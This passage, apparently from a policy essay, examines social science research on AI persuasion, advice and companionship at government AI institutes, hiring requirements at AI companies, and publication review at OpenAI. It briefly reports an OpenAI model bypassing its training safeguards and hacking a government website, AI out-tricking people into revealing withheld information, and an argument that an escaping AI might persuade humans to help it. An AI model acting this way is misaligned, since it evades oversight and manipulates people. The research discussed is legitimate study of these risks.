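This study needed both psychologists and engineers. Building the reward model required survey research, to collect tens of thousands of conversations and measure the change of opinion in each, and engineers who could train a model on the results. In Barry, Born and Weszkalnys's terms, the study is a clear case of synthesis, in which the social scientists' question came first.

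### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 study left open whether skilled people could do better. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

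The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours with it, the debaters made more factual claims but were not measurably more persuasive. Their earlier replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost at once. The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed.

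This is stronger evidence for the role of information than the correlation in the earlier study, because the researchers changed the speed and length themselves. It still doesn't separate the effect of facts from the effect of the amount of text.

In another experiment, which measured behaviour instead of opinions, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. However, the canvassers communicated in text, and they might do better on a doorstep.

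### Chatbot advice and AI companions

Chatbots also influence people without being told to persuade them. AISI researchers led by Lennart Luettgau ran a randomised controlled trial in 2025 with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. They were no better off in the long run than a control group that had chatted with the model about hobbies. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites this trial alongside another experiment, in which people rarely adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

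In a separate month-long RCT on companionship, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues followed about 3,500 people. They used steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to increase or decrease the same model's relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. They then measured the effects on people at each setting.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 percentage points. Moderately relationship-seeking models had the strongest effect. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen adds that people wanted more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less. Gausen also reports that emotional conversations briefly lifted people's mood but brought no lasting psychological or social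 benefit.

The evidence for a self-reinforcing cycle is weaker. People who felt more distress at being separated from the AI also wanted more companionship, but this is only a correlation. On average, people said goodbye to the model, a behavioural sign of attachment, about as often with the relationship-seeking version as with the relationship-avoiding one.

Even so, a psychologist at a company could already use this trial to show a product team that return visits don't prove satisfaction. It provides experimental evidence that people can come back more often while liking the product less.

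The team has also studied deception, using games in which about 16,000 people had a financial incentive to withhold information from an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than humans at getting participants to reveal it.

### What a state employer adds

AISI can publish findings that would embarrass a company. The persuasion study named the models whose claims were least accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, a higher share than for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older. An OpenAI employee would have needed the company's permission to publish that result.

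Governments have their own interests in AI, though. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presents AISI's research as a way to raise public confidence in the technology and so increase its adoption. A minister who has promised growth through AI may not welcome a study showing that people should use it less.

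Money for large experiments matters just as much. Tailoring arguments had an effect of 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. A trial with a few hundred people could not have distinguished this effect from zero, and commentators could have kept claiming that tailoring was decisive or that it had no effect. Professional canvassers in the follow-up study earned £140 an hour, which would quickly use up a typical university grant.

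AISI also tests some models before their release. This is its most unusual privilege, but it has helped social research less than one might expect. The persuasion study used open models and commercial models already in use, so a university with enough money and computing power could have run it. AISI describes pre-release testing as time-bound, and a month-long companionship trial may not fit into the time available.

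One faster method is to have a model talk to a simulated user and count the model's attempts at manipulation. Gausen objects that such tests measure only the model, while influence depends on who the user is, how long they talk and in what setting. AISI could test with simulated users before a launch and start the trial with real people on launch day. The trial's results would arrive too late to stop the release, but in time to change the next version.

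Early access to a model doesn't include the conversations of its users either, so a government psychologist still has to recruit participants.

### Dependence on companies and on Washington

AISI has no legal right to examine models. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give AISI early access to their models under voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

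Within weeks, the White House barred the UK from the latest American models, then reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. So the companies' consent may not secure access if their own government objects.

In November 2026, a parliamentary committee listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten critical weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator with legal powers, separate from AISI, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. The separation might help social scientists, since companies may talk more openly to a research body that can't fine them. But it would help only if the regulator had to consider evidence about people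 as well as cyber-attacks.

Voluntary access also gives an institute a reason to soften its criticism of AI companies, because a company that dislikes a study on emotional dependence could delay sharing its next model. There is no public evidence that this has happened at AISI, and the accuracy findings on GPT-4.5 suggest that its researchers are willing to name companies. But anyone could use GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could not have prevented those findings by withholding access.

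### The change of name in February 2025

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle argued that protecting the public from these threats would help the country use AI for economic growth, and said the institute's work would not change.

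The institute's remit did change on bias, at least. In its early pilot tests, the institute had examined whether language models gave people different career advice depending on their background. This is a good subject for a sociologist, but it had no obvious place in the remit after February 2025.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, said he was deeply concerned that bias had been explicitly removed from the government institute's remit. He warned that the narrower remit could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed, including some the government had promised to tackle through its institute.

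The government had a reasonable case for specialising, because a small institute can't study everything and existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, already oversee how organisations use AI. But those regulators don't test advanced models before release. If a model gives poorer advice to people from poorer families, a regulator would probably find out only after many of them had received the advice.

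Most of the other social research continued. The persuasion experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, spanning the change of name. The research agenda published that May still included the Human Influence team and introduced Societal Resilience. In September 2025 AISI published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and the papers on advice and companionship followed later that year. AISI's publication list includes 2026 entries from both teams.

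This research probably survived because AISI could describe it as security research. The agenda says that the Human Influence team's expertise informs other work, such as estimates of how AI might trick staff into helping a cyber-attack. Gausen similarly argues that an AI system trying to escape human control might need to talk someone into helping it. Both arguments are sound, but they favour some disciplines over others. It is much easier to explain why a security institute needs an expert on persuasion than why it needs an expert on housing discrimination.

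The Societal Resilience team may still have room for research on bias. It is supposed to focus on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to, and an automated decision about someone's benefits would fit that description. A sociologist could study how such a system treats different groups, as long as the proposal presented it as a question about resilience. Rewording a proposal is a small inconvenience, but a later minister could rule out this work as quickly as Kyle dropped bias.

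### AISI's grants and the October 2026 money

AISI pays outside researchers as well as its own staff. AISI's list of announcements shows how the subjects have shifted:

- In October 2024, before the change of name, it invited universities, companies and civil society groups to apply for up to £200,000 each for work on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the wider systems in which society uses AI. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million together.
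- In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, again with grants of up to £200,000. The priorities included protecting critical systems, preventing misuse and keeping humans in control.
- In February 2026 it announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, for which AISI and its partners had raised £27 million.

The share of AISI's grant funding that goes to social science is not public. Estimating it from project titles would be misleading, because a project on human oversight might involve running a psychology experiment or building software. Readers could calculate the share if AISI published the discipline of each lead researcher and the size of each award.

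HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, nearly twice its annual budget. The Treasury said the money was for testing new AI systems, research into their capabilities and risks, and technical standards. It did not set aside any for research on people.

Events that autumn explain the emphasis, since they would have made a minister deciding where to spend money think of hackers before psychologists. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

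Economists did better, with the same package including an additional £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, which studies productivity, growth, jobs and living standards. The institute is separate from the people who test models, although its subject overlaps with the Societal Resilience team's interest in the labour market. Economists who want to know which jobs the next model could do will need AISI staff who are willing to tell them. A few joint posts would be a cheap way to share this information.

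### What happened to NIST's sociotechnical work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once had one of the most ambitious government programmes on AI and society. In a 2022 publication, Reva Schwartz and colleagues at NIST argued that better data and statistics alone could not solve the problem of AI bias, because bias also comes from human judgement and institutions. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and organisations that use it.

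NIST tried to turn this into a method of measurement. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched in May 2024, combined model tests, attempts to break the model, and field tests in which people used it under ordinary conditions. Training in ethnography or survey research would have been useful in the field tests, because a system can pass every laboratory test and still mislead the people who rely on it.

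The US AI Safety Institute at NIST also began with social scientists in senior posts. Rob Reich, a political scientist from Stanford, was a senior adviser, and Adam Russell, who trained as an anthropologist, was chief vision officer.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July it told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. ARIA covered more than these subjects, but an official would now have had good reason to hesitate before proposing a field study of unequal treatment.

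The centre now concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks". Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists tampering with training data and help with chemical or biological weapons, and SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* adds offensive hacking. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, and Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who also directs NIST, took over as acting director. No psychologist, sociologist or anthropologist can be documented on the centre's current staff, though it may employ some without saying so.

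The centre can still study social questions when they concern a rival country. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, it measured how often they repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. A political scientist would recognise this as research on propaganda. As in Britain, a topic is more likely to be studied if officials can describe it as a security matter, but the American centre has far less room to study social questions. Britain's AISI has a standing team that can study any persuasive model, regardless of who made it.

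### Canada's grants through CIFAR

Canada relies more on researchers outside government. It launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, less than AISI receives in a single year. Government scientists carry out part of the research, and academics propose the rest to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs the institute's grant programme. Catherine Régis, a law professor, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist, became the programme's co-directors.

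Two of the early awards funded teams to build practical tools over two years. One team is working on how courts can deal with AI-generated evidence, and the other is studying bias against people who speak non-standard dialects of English. The British government had ruled out a focus on bias only months earlier, so the dialect proposal would have had a much better chance of funding in Canada than in Britain.

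The Canadian design gives researchers some protection from sudden policy changes. A minister can rename an institute quickly, but would find it awkward to cancel a grant that an independent organisation has already awarded. However, a professor with a grant isn't present when officials discuss a new model, and C$50 million would not pay for many trials with 77,000 people. There is no documented permanent team of social scientists at the Canadian institute itself.

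### Australia and the EU AI Office

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who has also worked with the Royal Australian Air Force, is the first general manager of Australia's AI Safety Institute. *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026), a commentary of uncertain reliability, gives the budget as A$29.9 million over four years and says that the institute will study both the risks of models and the harms they cause in use. The work on harms could create roles for social scientists, but Conroy's own discipline doesn't show whom she will hire, and there is no evidence yet of a social science team.

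A small institute could borrow expertise instead of building it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement that allows shared research and staff exchanges with AISI. If a Human Influence researcher spent six months in Canberra, Australia could repeat the persuasion or companionship trials with its own population. This would also help AISI, because its large trials have mostly recruited people in the UK. However, the announcement is mainly about cyber-attacks, so someone would have to request an exchange of this kind.

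The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British, Canadian and Australian institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines. The code of practice that accompanies the act names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. A psychologist at the AI Office could therefore use these powers to obtain evidence that one at the British institute gets only if a company volunteers it.

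The office probably does not have many psychologists. The Commission's original staffing plan mentioned economists, lawyers, policy specialists and technology specialists, and no psychologist or sociologist is documented among the people who evaluate models. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million, with separate contracts for harmful manipulation and for sociotechnical risks. Contractors can design good experiments, but the office will still need someone on staff who can tell whether a manipulation test measures effects on people or only what the model writes.

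## Hiring: which disciplines and methods get in

An organisation largely decides which kinds of social science it can do when it writes its job advertisements. Research jobs on AI and society are often open to several disciplines but require skills that only some people in those disciplines have.

### A research assistant's job in London

The AI Security Institute advertised a six-month Research Assistant post on its Human Influence team, which studies persuasion and companionship. In the advertisement, which closed on 1 June 2026, the institute hoped for experience in at least one of six areas, including psychology and cognitive science.

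The required skills were narrower. Applicants needed strong coding skills in Python or R, knowledge of how developers train and test advanced models, and experience running experiments on people. They also needed advanced statistics such as multilevel regression, a method for data in which some answers come from the same person or group. A researcher learns less, for example, from 20 ratings of a chatbot by one participant than from one rating each by 20 participants.

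Experimental psychologists could meet most of these requirements, since many learn R as students. But a clinical psychologist who has spent ten years treating patients, or a social psychologist who works mainly through interviews, would probably lack the coding and statistics. The requirement for experiments on people would exclude many computer scientists. The institute encouraged people who fell short of some criteria to apply, though.

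The job was at Level 3, which pays £65,000 to £75,000. This consists of a base salary of £37,150 and a "technical allowance" of £27,850 to £37,850. The allowance makes up 43% of total pay at the bottom of the range and just over 50% at the top.

The institute says it pays outside the government's usual framework for digital jobs because the role needs deep technical expertise in AI safety, robustness and AI architectures. Officially, then, the allowance is for knowledge of AI systems. A psychologist who gets the job receives the full allowance, while an anthropologist on the same base salary in a post not classed as technical might earn little more than half as much.

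The allowance's share of pay depends partly on civil service pay scales. Later that month, the AI Security Institute advertised a *Research Engineer* post with the same Level 3 total but a base salary of £39,850, which cut the allowance's share to between 39% and 47%. The institute seems to choose a competitive total and use the allowance to make up the difference between that and base salary. The split affects pensions because the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only. For the research assistant, that is about £10,760 a year, compared with £18,830 if the contribution were based on a full £65,000 salary.

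The engineer would join a team that studies crime, trust in information and psychological well-being. The institute required the ability to write maintainable Python code and listed a social science specialism only as desirable.

### What the companies ask for

In 2025 Anthropic advertised for a societal-impacts scientist who had combined quantitative and qualitative methods and could write Python and fine-tune models. The pay was $280,000 to $425,000 a year. When Anthropic advertised the same job title in 2026, it looked for a background in machine learning, data science or another technical field, counted earlier research on societal impacts as a bonus, and no longer mentioned qualitative methods. The pay range had risen to $350,000–$850,000. The later post was in a group that works on the model itself, so other parts of the team may still want people who can do interviews.

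OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* role is on a team that studies public input into models' values and the effects of humanlike AI. These subjects belong partly to political science and psychology, but OpenAI names neither field in the job posting. It asks for Python and AI-safety methods, such as training models on human feedback. The role pays $380,000 plus equity. OpenAI also seeks strong machine-learning engineers, for a role titled *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, to join a team that studies emotional intelligence and how ChatGPT treats its users.

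Economists have less trouble with such requirements because their training already includes much of what companies want. For its *Economist* role, OpenAI asks for a doctorate in economics or a related quantitative field, along with knowledge of econometrics, SQL (a language for querying databases) and a programming language such as Python or R. The salary is $266,000 to $385,000, close to the technical researcher's.

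Google DeepMind has made some clear exceptions. Applicants for its *Senior Psychologist* post, which closed in November 2025, needed a doctorate in psychology, including clinical psychology, or a related field, but did not need to code. The psychologist would write guidelines for healthy interaction with AI, especially for children, and turn them into training data and tests. The salary was $174,000 to $258,000. In a later version of the advert, Google DeepMind opened the post to sociologists but added "technical understanding of the AI model development pipeline" to the criteria.

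Google DeepMind's *Organizational AI Researcher, DeepMind* (2026) was also open to people who don't code. It required four years of research using methods such as RCTs and field studies, and offered $232,000 to $252,000. The company's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) named the widest range of disciplines, including sociology, philosophy and law, but it required two years of experience with machine-learning or AI research as well as two years in a social field. The company might count a sociologist's studies of AI towards the AI requirement, but the wording would probably put many sociologists off.

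| Post | Degree fields | Coding | Experiments | Interviews or fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, research assistant | Any relevant bachelor's degree | Python or R | Required, on people | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, societal impacts, 2025 | Any related bachelor's degree | Python and fine-tuning | Not specified | Qualitative methods wanted |
| Anthropic, societal impacts, 2026 | Any related bachelor's degree; technical background wanted | Machine-learning experience | Tests of models | Not mentioned |
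| OpenAI, Trustworthy AI | None named | Python or similar | Part of the job | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, economist | Economics or a related quantitative field | SQL and Python, R or similar | Experimental or observational data | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, psychologist | Psychology, education and technology, or related | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, organisational researcher | Behavioural, organisational or related | Not mentioned | RCTs given as an example | Field studies given as an example |
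| Google DeepMind, social sciences | Nine named, from sociology to computer science | AI research experience | Preferred | Not mentioned |

Six of the eight posts list coding or machine learning experience, and two mention qualitative or field methods. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common each requirement is across the industry. It leaves out Meta and Microsoft, and the two OpenAI advertisements are undated. Employers sometimes hire people who don't match the advertisement. The salaries are hard to compare because the posts include a six-month assistant's job in London and a senior scientist's job in San Francisco.

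Interviewers and clinicians can also enter a company by other routes. OpenAI's *Mixed Methods UX Researcher* role requires at least seven years of user or market research, including skill in interviews, and its *Strategic Risk Analyst, Behavioral & Psychological Risk* role requires five years in forensic, clinical or trust-and-safety work. The filter therefore affects what these people work on at OpenAI, but doesn't keep them out altogether. A user researcher mostly studies how people use and experience a product, and a risk analyst studies dangerous uses of it, so neither job is an obvious place to study whether the product is changing family life.

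### Why employers want social scientists who can code

A researcher who can write a database query doesn't have to wait for an engineer to run it. This matters most in small teams like Anthropic's, which had nine people in 2025, because a colleague who can't use the shared tools makes work for everyone else.

Large studies also need code. Researchers on the UK institute's persuasion experiments needed it to assign tens of thousands of people to conditions, connect them to the models and analyse the conversations. A psychologist who understands each step is more likely to notice when the software has assigned people wrongly.

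Technical skill can also earn engineers' trust, as it did for Shannon Conley in the genetics laboratory, but she learned her skills after she arrived. An employer could likewise spend a good ethnographer's first two months on technical training.

The argument for requiring fluent programming is also getting weaker. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and a psychologist can use similar help to build an analysis. They still need enough statistical judgement to notice when the analysis is wrong. Employers could reasonably keep testing that judgement but drop the coding test for people whose main skill isn't programming.

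### Which questions go unasked

A team whose members all run online experiments will tend to choose questions that those experiments can answer. OpenAI wants its Trustworthy AI researchers to make "nebulous policy problems" technically tractable and measurable. This is useful work, but some problems lose an important part of their meaning when researchers reduce them to a score.

Researchers from different disciplines would ask different questions about a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. An experimenter can measure loneliness before and after a month of use. An ethnographer who visits the family might find that the parents encouraged the habit because it stopped arguments at dinner. A clinician might recognise that the teenager is using the late-night conversations to avoid sleep, as they once did with video games. A historian could ask how families and schools came to accept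 or restrict earlier technologies, and how long that took. Someone who only had a dataset of chatbot conversations would not think to ask most of these questions.

The filter can also make a team look more diverse than it is. An organisation may hire a psychologist, a sociologist and a political scientist who all analyse large datasets in Python. They will disagree about some things but will probably agree that a large dataset is the right place to start. If they write the next job advertisement, they are likely to ask for the same skills.

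### What AI-run interviews keep and lose

Anthropic's interview project is a good test of whether a company can get the benefits of qualitative research without many qualitative researchers. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on interviews with 80,508 people in 70 languages. According to the newsletter writer benn, in *Compacting*, the company had interviewed 112,846 people but discarded about 32,000 interviews that were unserious or had very little in them.

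Anthropic describes a method that still involves people at each stage. Researchers set the study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide and the researchers revise it. In this study, Claude asked everyone the same main questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and based its follow-up questions on their replies. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories and picked out quotations. Researchers checked the sorting by hand and reviewed the quotations for private details.

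Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude followed up by asking what this would make possible, some turned out to want more time with their families. A tick-box survey would probably have recorded only the first answer.

In the interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One user in South Korea confided in Claude during a difficult period with a friend and later regretted it because the friendship ended. In a passage that benn quotes from the study's appendix, Anthropic's researchers report hearing about grief and mental-health crises that their human interviewers rarely encounter. They suspect that people are more open with a machine because they feel less embarrassed. Research on dependence could benefit a lot from this openness.

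Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, argue that such a tool collects qualitative data without doing qualitative inquiry. One reason they give is that an AI interviewer has no "positionality", the relation between a researcher's own life and the people being studied. For example, someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too. Another reason is that AI can't be reflexive, meaning it can't examine how its own background and choices affect what people tell it. They also object that the interviewer follows instructions and can't adapt as a person would, but the answers about family time suggest that it adapts reasonably well.

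The point about positionality is more serious, although Claude arguably does have a position, because it is the product people are being asked about and belongs to the company asking. The South Korean user addressed the interviewer as "you" when describing the conversations that had replaced the friend. A person might soften a complaint to Claude, as a diner might to the chef. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer from outside the company and comparing the two groups' answers.

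Fieldwork also changes the researchers, as benn illustrates with *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank study from the late 1990s. Almost 400 people spent about two years gathering the views of some 60,000 people in 23 countries, while Anthropic's project took 25 people about three months. The World Bank's team in Uzbekistan wrote that the work had given them a new sympathy for their own people. Anthropic's staff also report being moved, but they read selected quotations and summaries and could not see the homes and workplaces people described.

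The sample also limits the findings, because it contained only Claude users. Claude asked them about their hopes before their fears, and rated 67% of them as positive about AI overall. In a separate survey of the American public, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The two questions are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a product manager who read only the interviews might get too positive an impression. For its analysis of the economic answers, Anthropic also had Claude infer people's occupations from passing remarks, whereas a human interviewer could have asked.

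The project, which Anthropic calls "a new form of social science", is probably closer to a very large open-ended survey with good follow-up questions. It can show that comfort and fear of dependence often occur in the same person, but not how one leads to the other over a year. To learn that, Anthropic could ask some of the people who mention dependence to agree to several visits from a trained interviewer. It would need the qualitative skills it left out of its 2026 advertisement.

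### A small part of overall hiring

Research of any kind makes up a small share of the jobs these companies advertise. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the jobs open in early March 2026. Research accounted for 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work accounted for 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

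They also counted 21 posts on OpenAI's custom chips, or 3% of its listings. That implies roughly 700 open posts, about 50 of them in research. Social scientists would compete for only some of those 50, although a few more might find work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI lists its economist under Finance, for example.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that a job listing may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that open posts don't show who already works at a company. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. With so few posts, a single requirement in one advertisement can determine whether a company has any ethnographers.

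### What a recruiter can change

A recruiter can start by setting requirements for the team instead of for each person. OpenAI does this for subject knowledge in its economist post. It doesn't expect applicants to cover every area and wants a team with complementary strengths. It could do the same for methods. A team of five might need three people who code well, one who can do long interviews and one with clinical experience.

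The interview panel should include someone from the applicant's discipline, borrowed from a university if necessary, because an engineer may not be able to tell whether an ethnographer's work is careful or just well told. The panel can also replace the coding test with a sample of the work, such as giving applicants ten interview transcripts and asking what they would want to find out next. The panel's judgement matters particularly at Anthropic because, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, the company doesn't negotiate pay, so an applicant whom the panel places too low can't correct the mistake by bargaining.

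Companies also have staff who could check whether their hiring requirements work. For the role *People Research Data Scientist AI Fairness and Bias*, OpenAI seeks experience in areas such as validating hiring and promotion decisions. Someone with that experience could compare social scientists' scores on a coding test with how useful their research later was. Collecting enough cases for a firm answer would take years, but even a review of the first 20 hires might show that the test had little to do with the job.

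Promotion criteria matter as much as hiring, because people learn to do the work that gets them promoted. Employers rarely publish these criteria, but their job advertisements give some clues. Anthropic expects senior societal-impacts researchers to do hands-on technical work and help set the research direction. At the UK institute, Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the rise from at most £135,000 to £145,000 comes entirely from the technical allowance. A senior sociologist there might therefore earn more by learning to train models than by getting better at sociology.

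Separate criteria would let researchers advance through excellent work in their own field. A manager could give credit for a long field study that produced one paper, or for showing that a popular measure was misleading. Anthropic said in a 2026 advertisement that it values people who write up null or unexpected results well, and it could also use that as a criterion for promotion. Under dual reporting, the senior person from the researcher's own field could apply these criteria. The salary bands should match those of technical colleagues, or people will soon see the separate route as inferior.

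An organisation that hires two people from the same discipline so that neither is isolated should choose people with different methods, such as one psychologist who runs experiments and another who has worked with patients. If it can afford only one post, it could hire the person whose methods the team lacks and pay an outside specialist to review their work for a few days a month.

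## Setting the terms for publication

Researchers at AI companies usually need their employer's permission to publish, even if they choose their own research questions. The people who give that permission may also be responsible for the company's sales, legal risks or relations with governments.

### How a company reviews its employees' papers

AI companies rarely publish their rules for reviewing staff research before publication, but large companies tend to follow similar steps. Suppose an economist finds that businesses hire fewer graduates after buying a chatbot. The economist's manager reads the draft first and checks the method. Lawyers look for legal risks, privacy staff for anything that could identify a customer, and security staff for details that would help an attacker. The communications and policy teams consider how journalists and politicians will react. If the reviewers disagree,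 an executive decides.

Few researchers would object to removing a customer's name or correcting a wrong number. Requests about tone, timing or context are harder to judge. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. A manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. Such a request can change what readers conclude from a paper even if all its numbers stay the same.

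A company can also keep a finding from the public without refusing permission to publish. Each reviewer can ask for one more analysis, and by the time the economist has finished them all, the company may have replaced the model, making the results look out of date. Narrowing the research agenda is even harder to detect. If the manager assigns the economist to a study of time savings instead, nobody writes the paper on graduates, so the company never has to refuse it. Researchers also learn which drafts get through quickly and may stop proposing the others.

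All of this can happen without bad faith, because small teams have to drop projects and early results often need more analysis. But outsiders see only the published papers, so they can't tell whether an organisation left work unpublished for reasons like these or because it was convenient.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He led its policy research and later advised its executives on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He resigned in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy, but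 for him the limits had "become too much".

He also wanted to be less biased, had too little time for some of his research, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He could not say which reason mattered most.

Brundage's account is good evidence that review at OpenAI had become a burden, because he signed it and knew the rules well. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed bad news, since he did not name a paper that the company had stopped, and a company can end up with too many reviewers simply because more people pay attention to what it publishes. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the company had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say, which goes further than Brundage's own words.

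Meyer also recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was not an employee and the paper had already come out, but a junior researcher who heard about Altman's reaction would have had good reason to choose a safer topic.

### Cunningham and the economic research team

OpenAI's economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, had been part of Brundage's group. As OpenAI broke up the group, they moved under a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had worked in the Biden White House. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment that October, it said he would study jobs, growth and long-term labour-market trends. It also hoped the work would help policymakers "maximize the benefits of AI" and help businesses grow. The research would conflict with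 those goals if a study found that the benefits were small or the harms were large.

Tom Cunningham was one of the team's economists. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms that he worked there, co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT and has since joined METR, a non-profit. It gives no reason for his move.

The reasons come from a December 2025 WIRED report based largely on unnamed sources. Four people said that OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish negative findings, such as evidence on the jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two members of the team had left over it. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) dates Cunningham's departure to September of that year. According to WIRED's sources, his farewell message described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

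Cunningham sent that message to colleagues and did not publish it, so the quotation depends on WIRED's sources. Later accounts made it harsher. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, paraphrased it as "propaganda arm", a phrase that WIRED's sources did not attribute to Cunningham. Landymore also cites an economist who had worked with OpenAI and complained anonymously to WIRED that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

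WIRED also reported that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is known for his work in political damage control. If the report is right, the head of the research team has a manager whose main job is to protect the company's position with governments and the public. That would give Lehane an easy way to interfere with the team's work, though it does not prove that he has.

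The evidence for the company's reply is stronger, because WIRED saw the message. Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff on Slack that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He added that people also expect a company that puts AI into the world to "take agency for the outcomes", so OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research. OpenAI denied suppressing research, and its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

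A bigger team can publish more and still avoid certain subjects, so the expansion doesn't settle the matter. Kwon has a better argument, because a company that finds a problem with its product should try to fix it. But if the company waits for a solution before it publishes, the public will learn about the hardest problems to solve last.

In spring 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in The New York Times that OpenAI had adopted more or less that rule. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on Sun's report, lists five projects that Lehane had stopped or sidelined, according to Sun's anonymous sources:

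- the environmental effects of AI
- differences between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- differences between cities and rural areas
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts.

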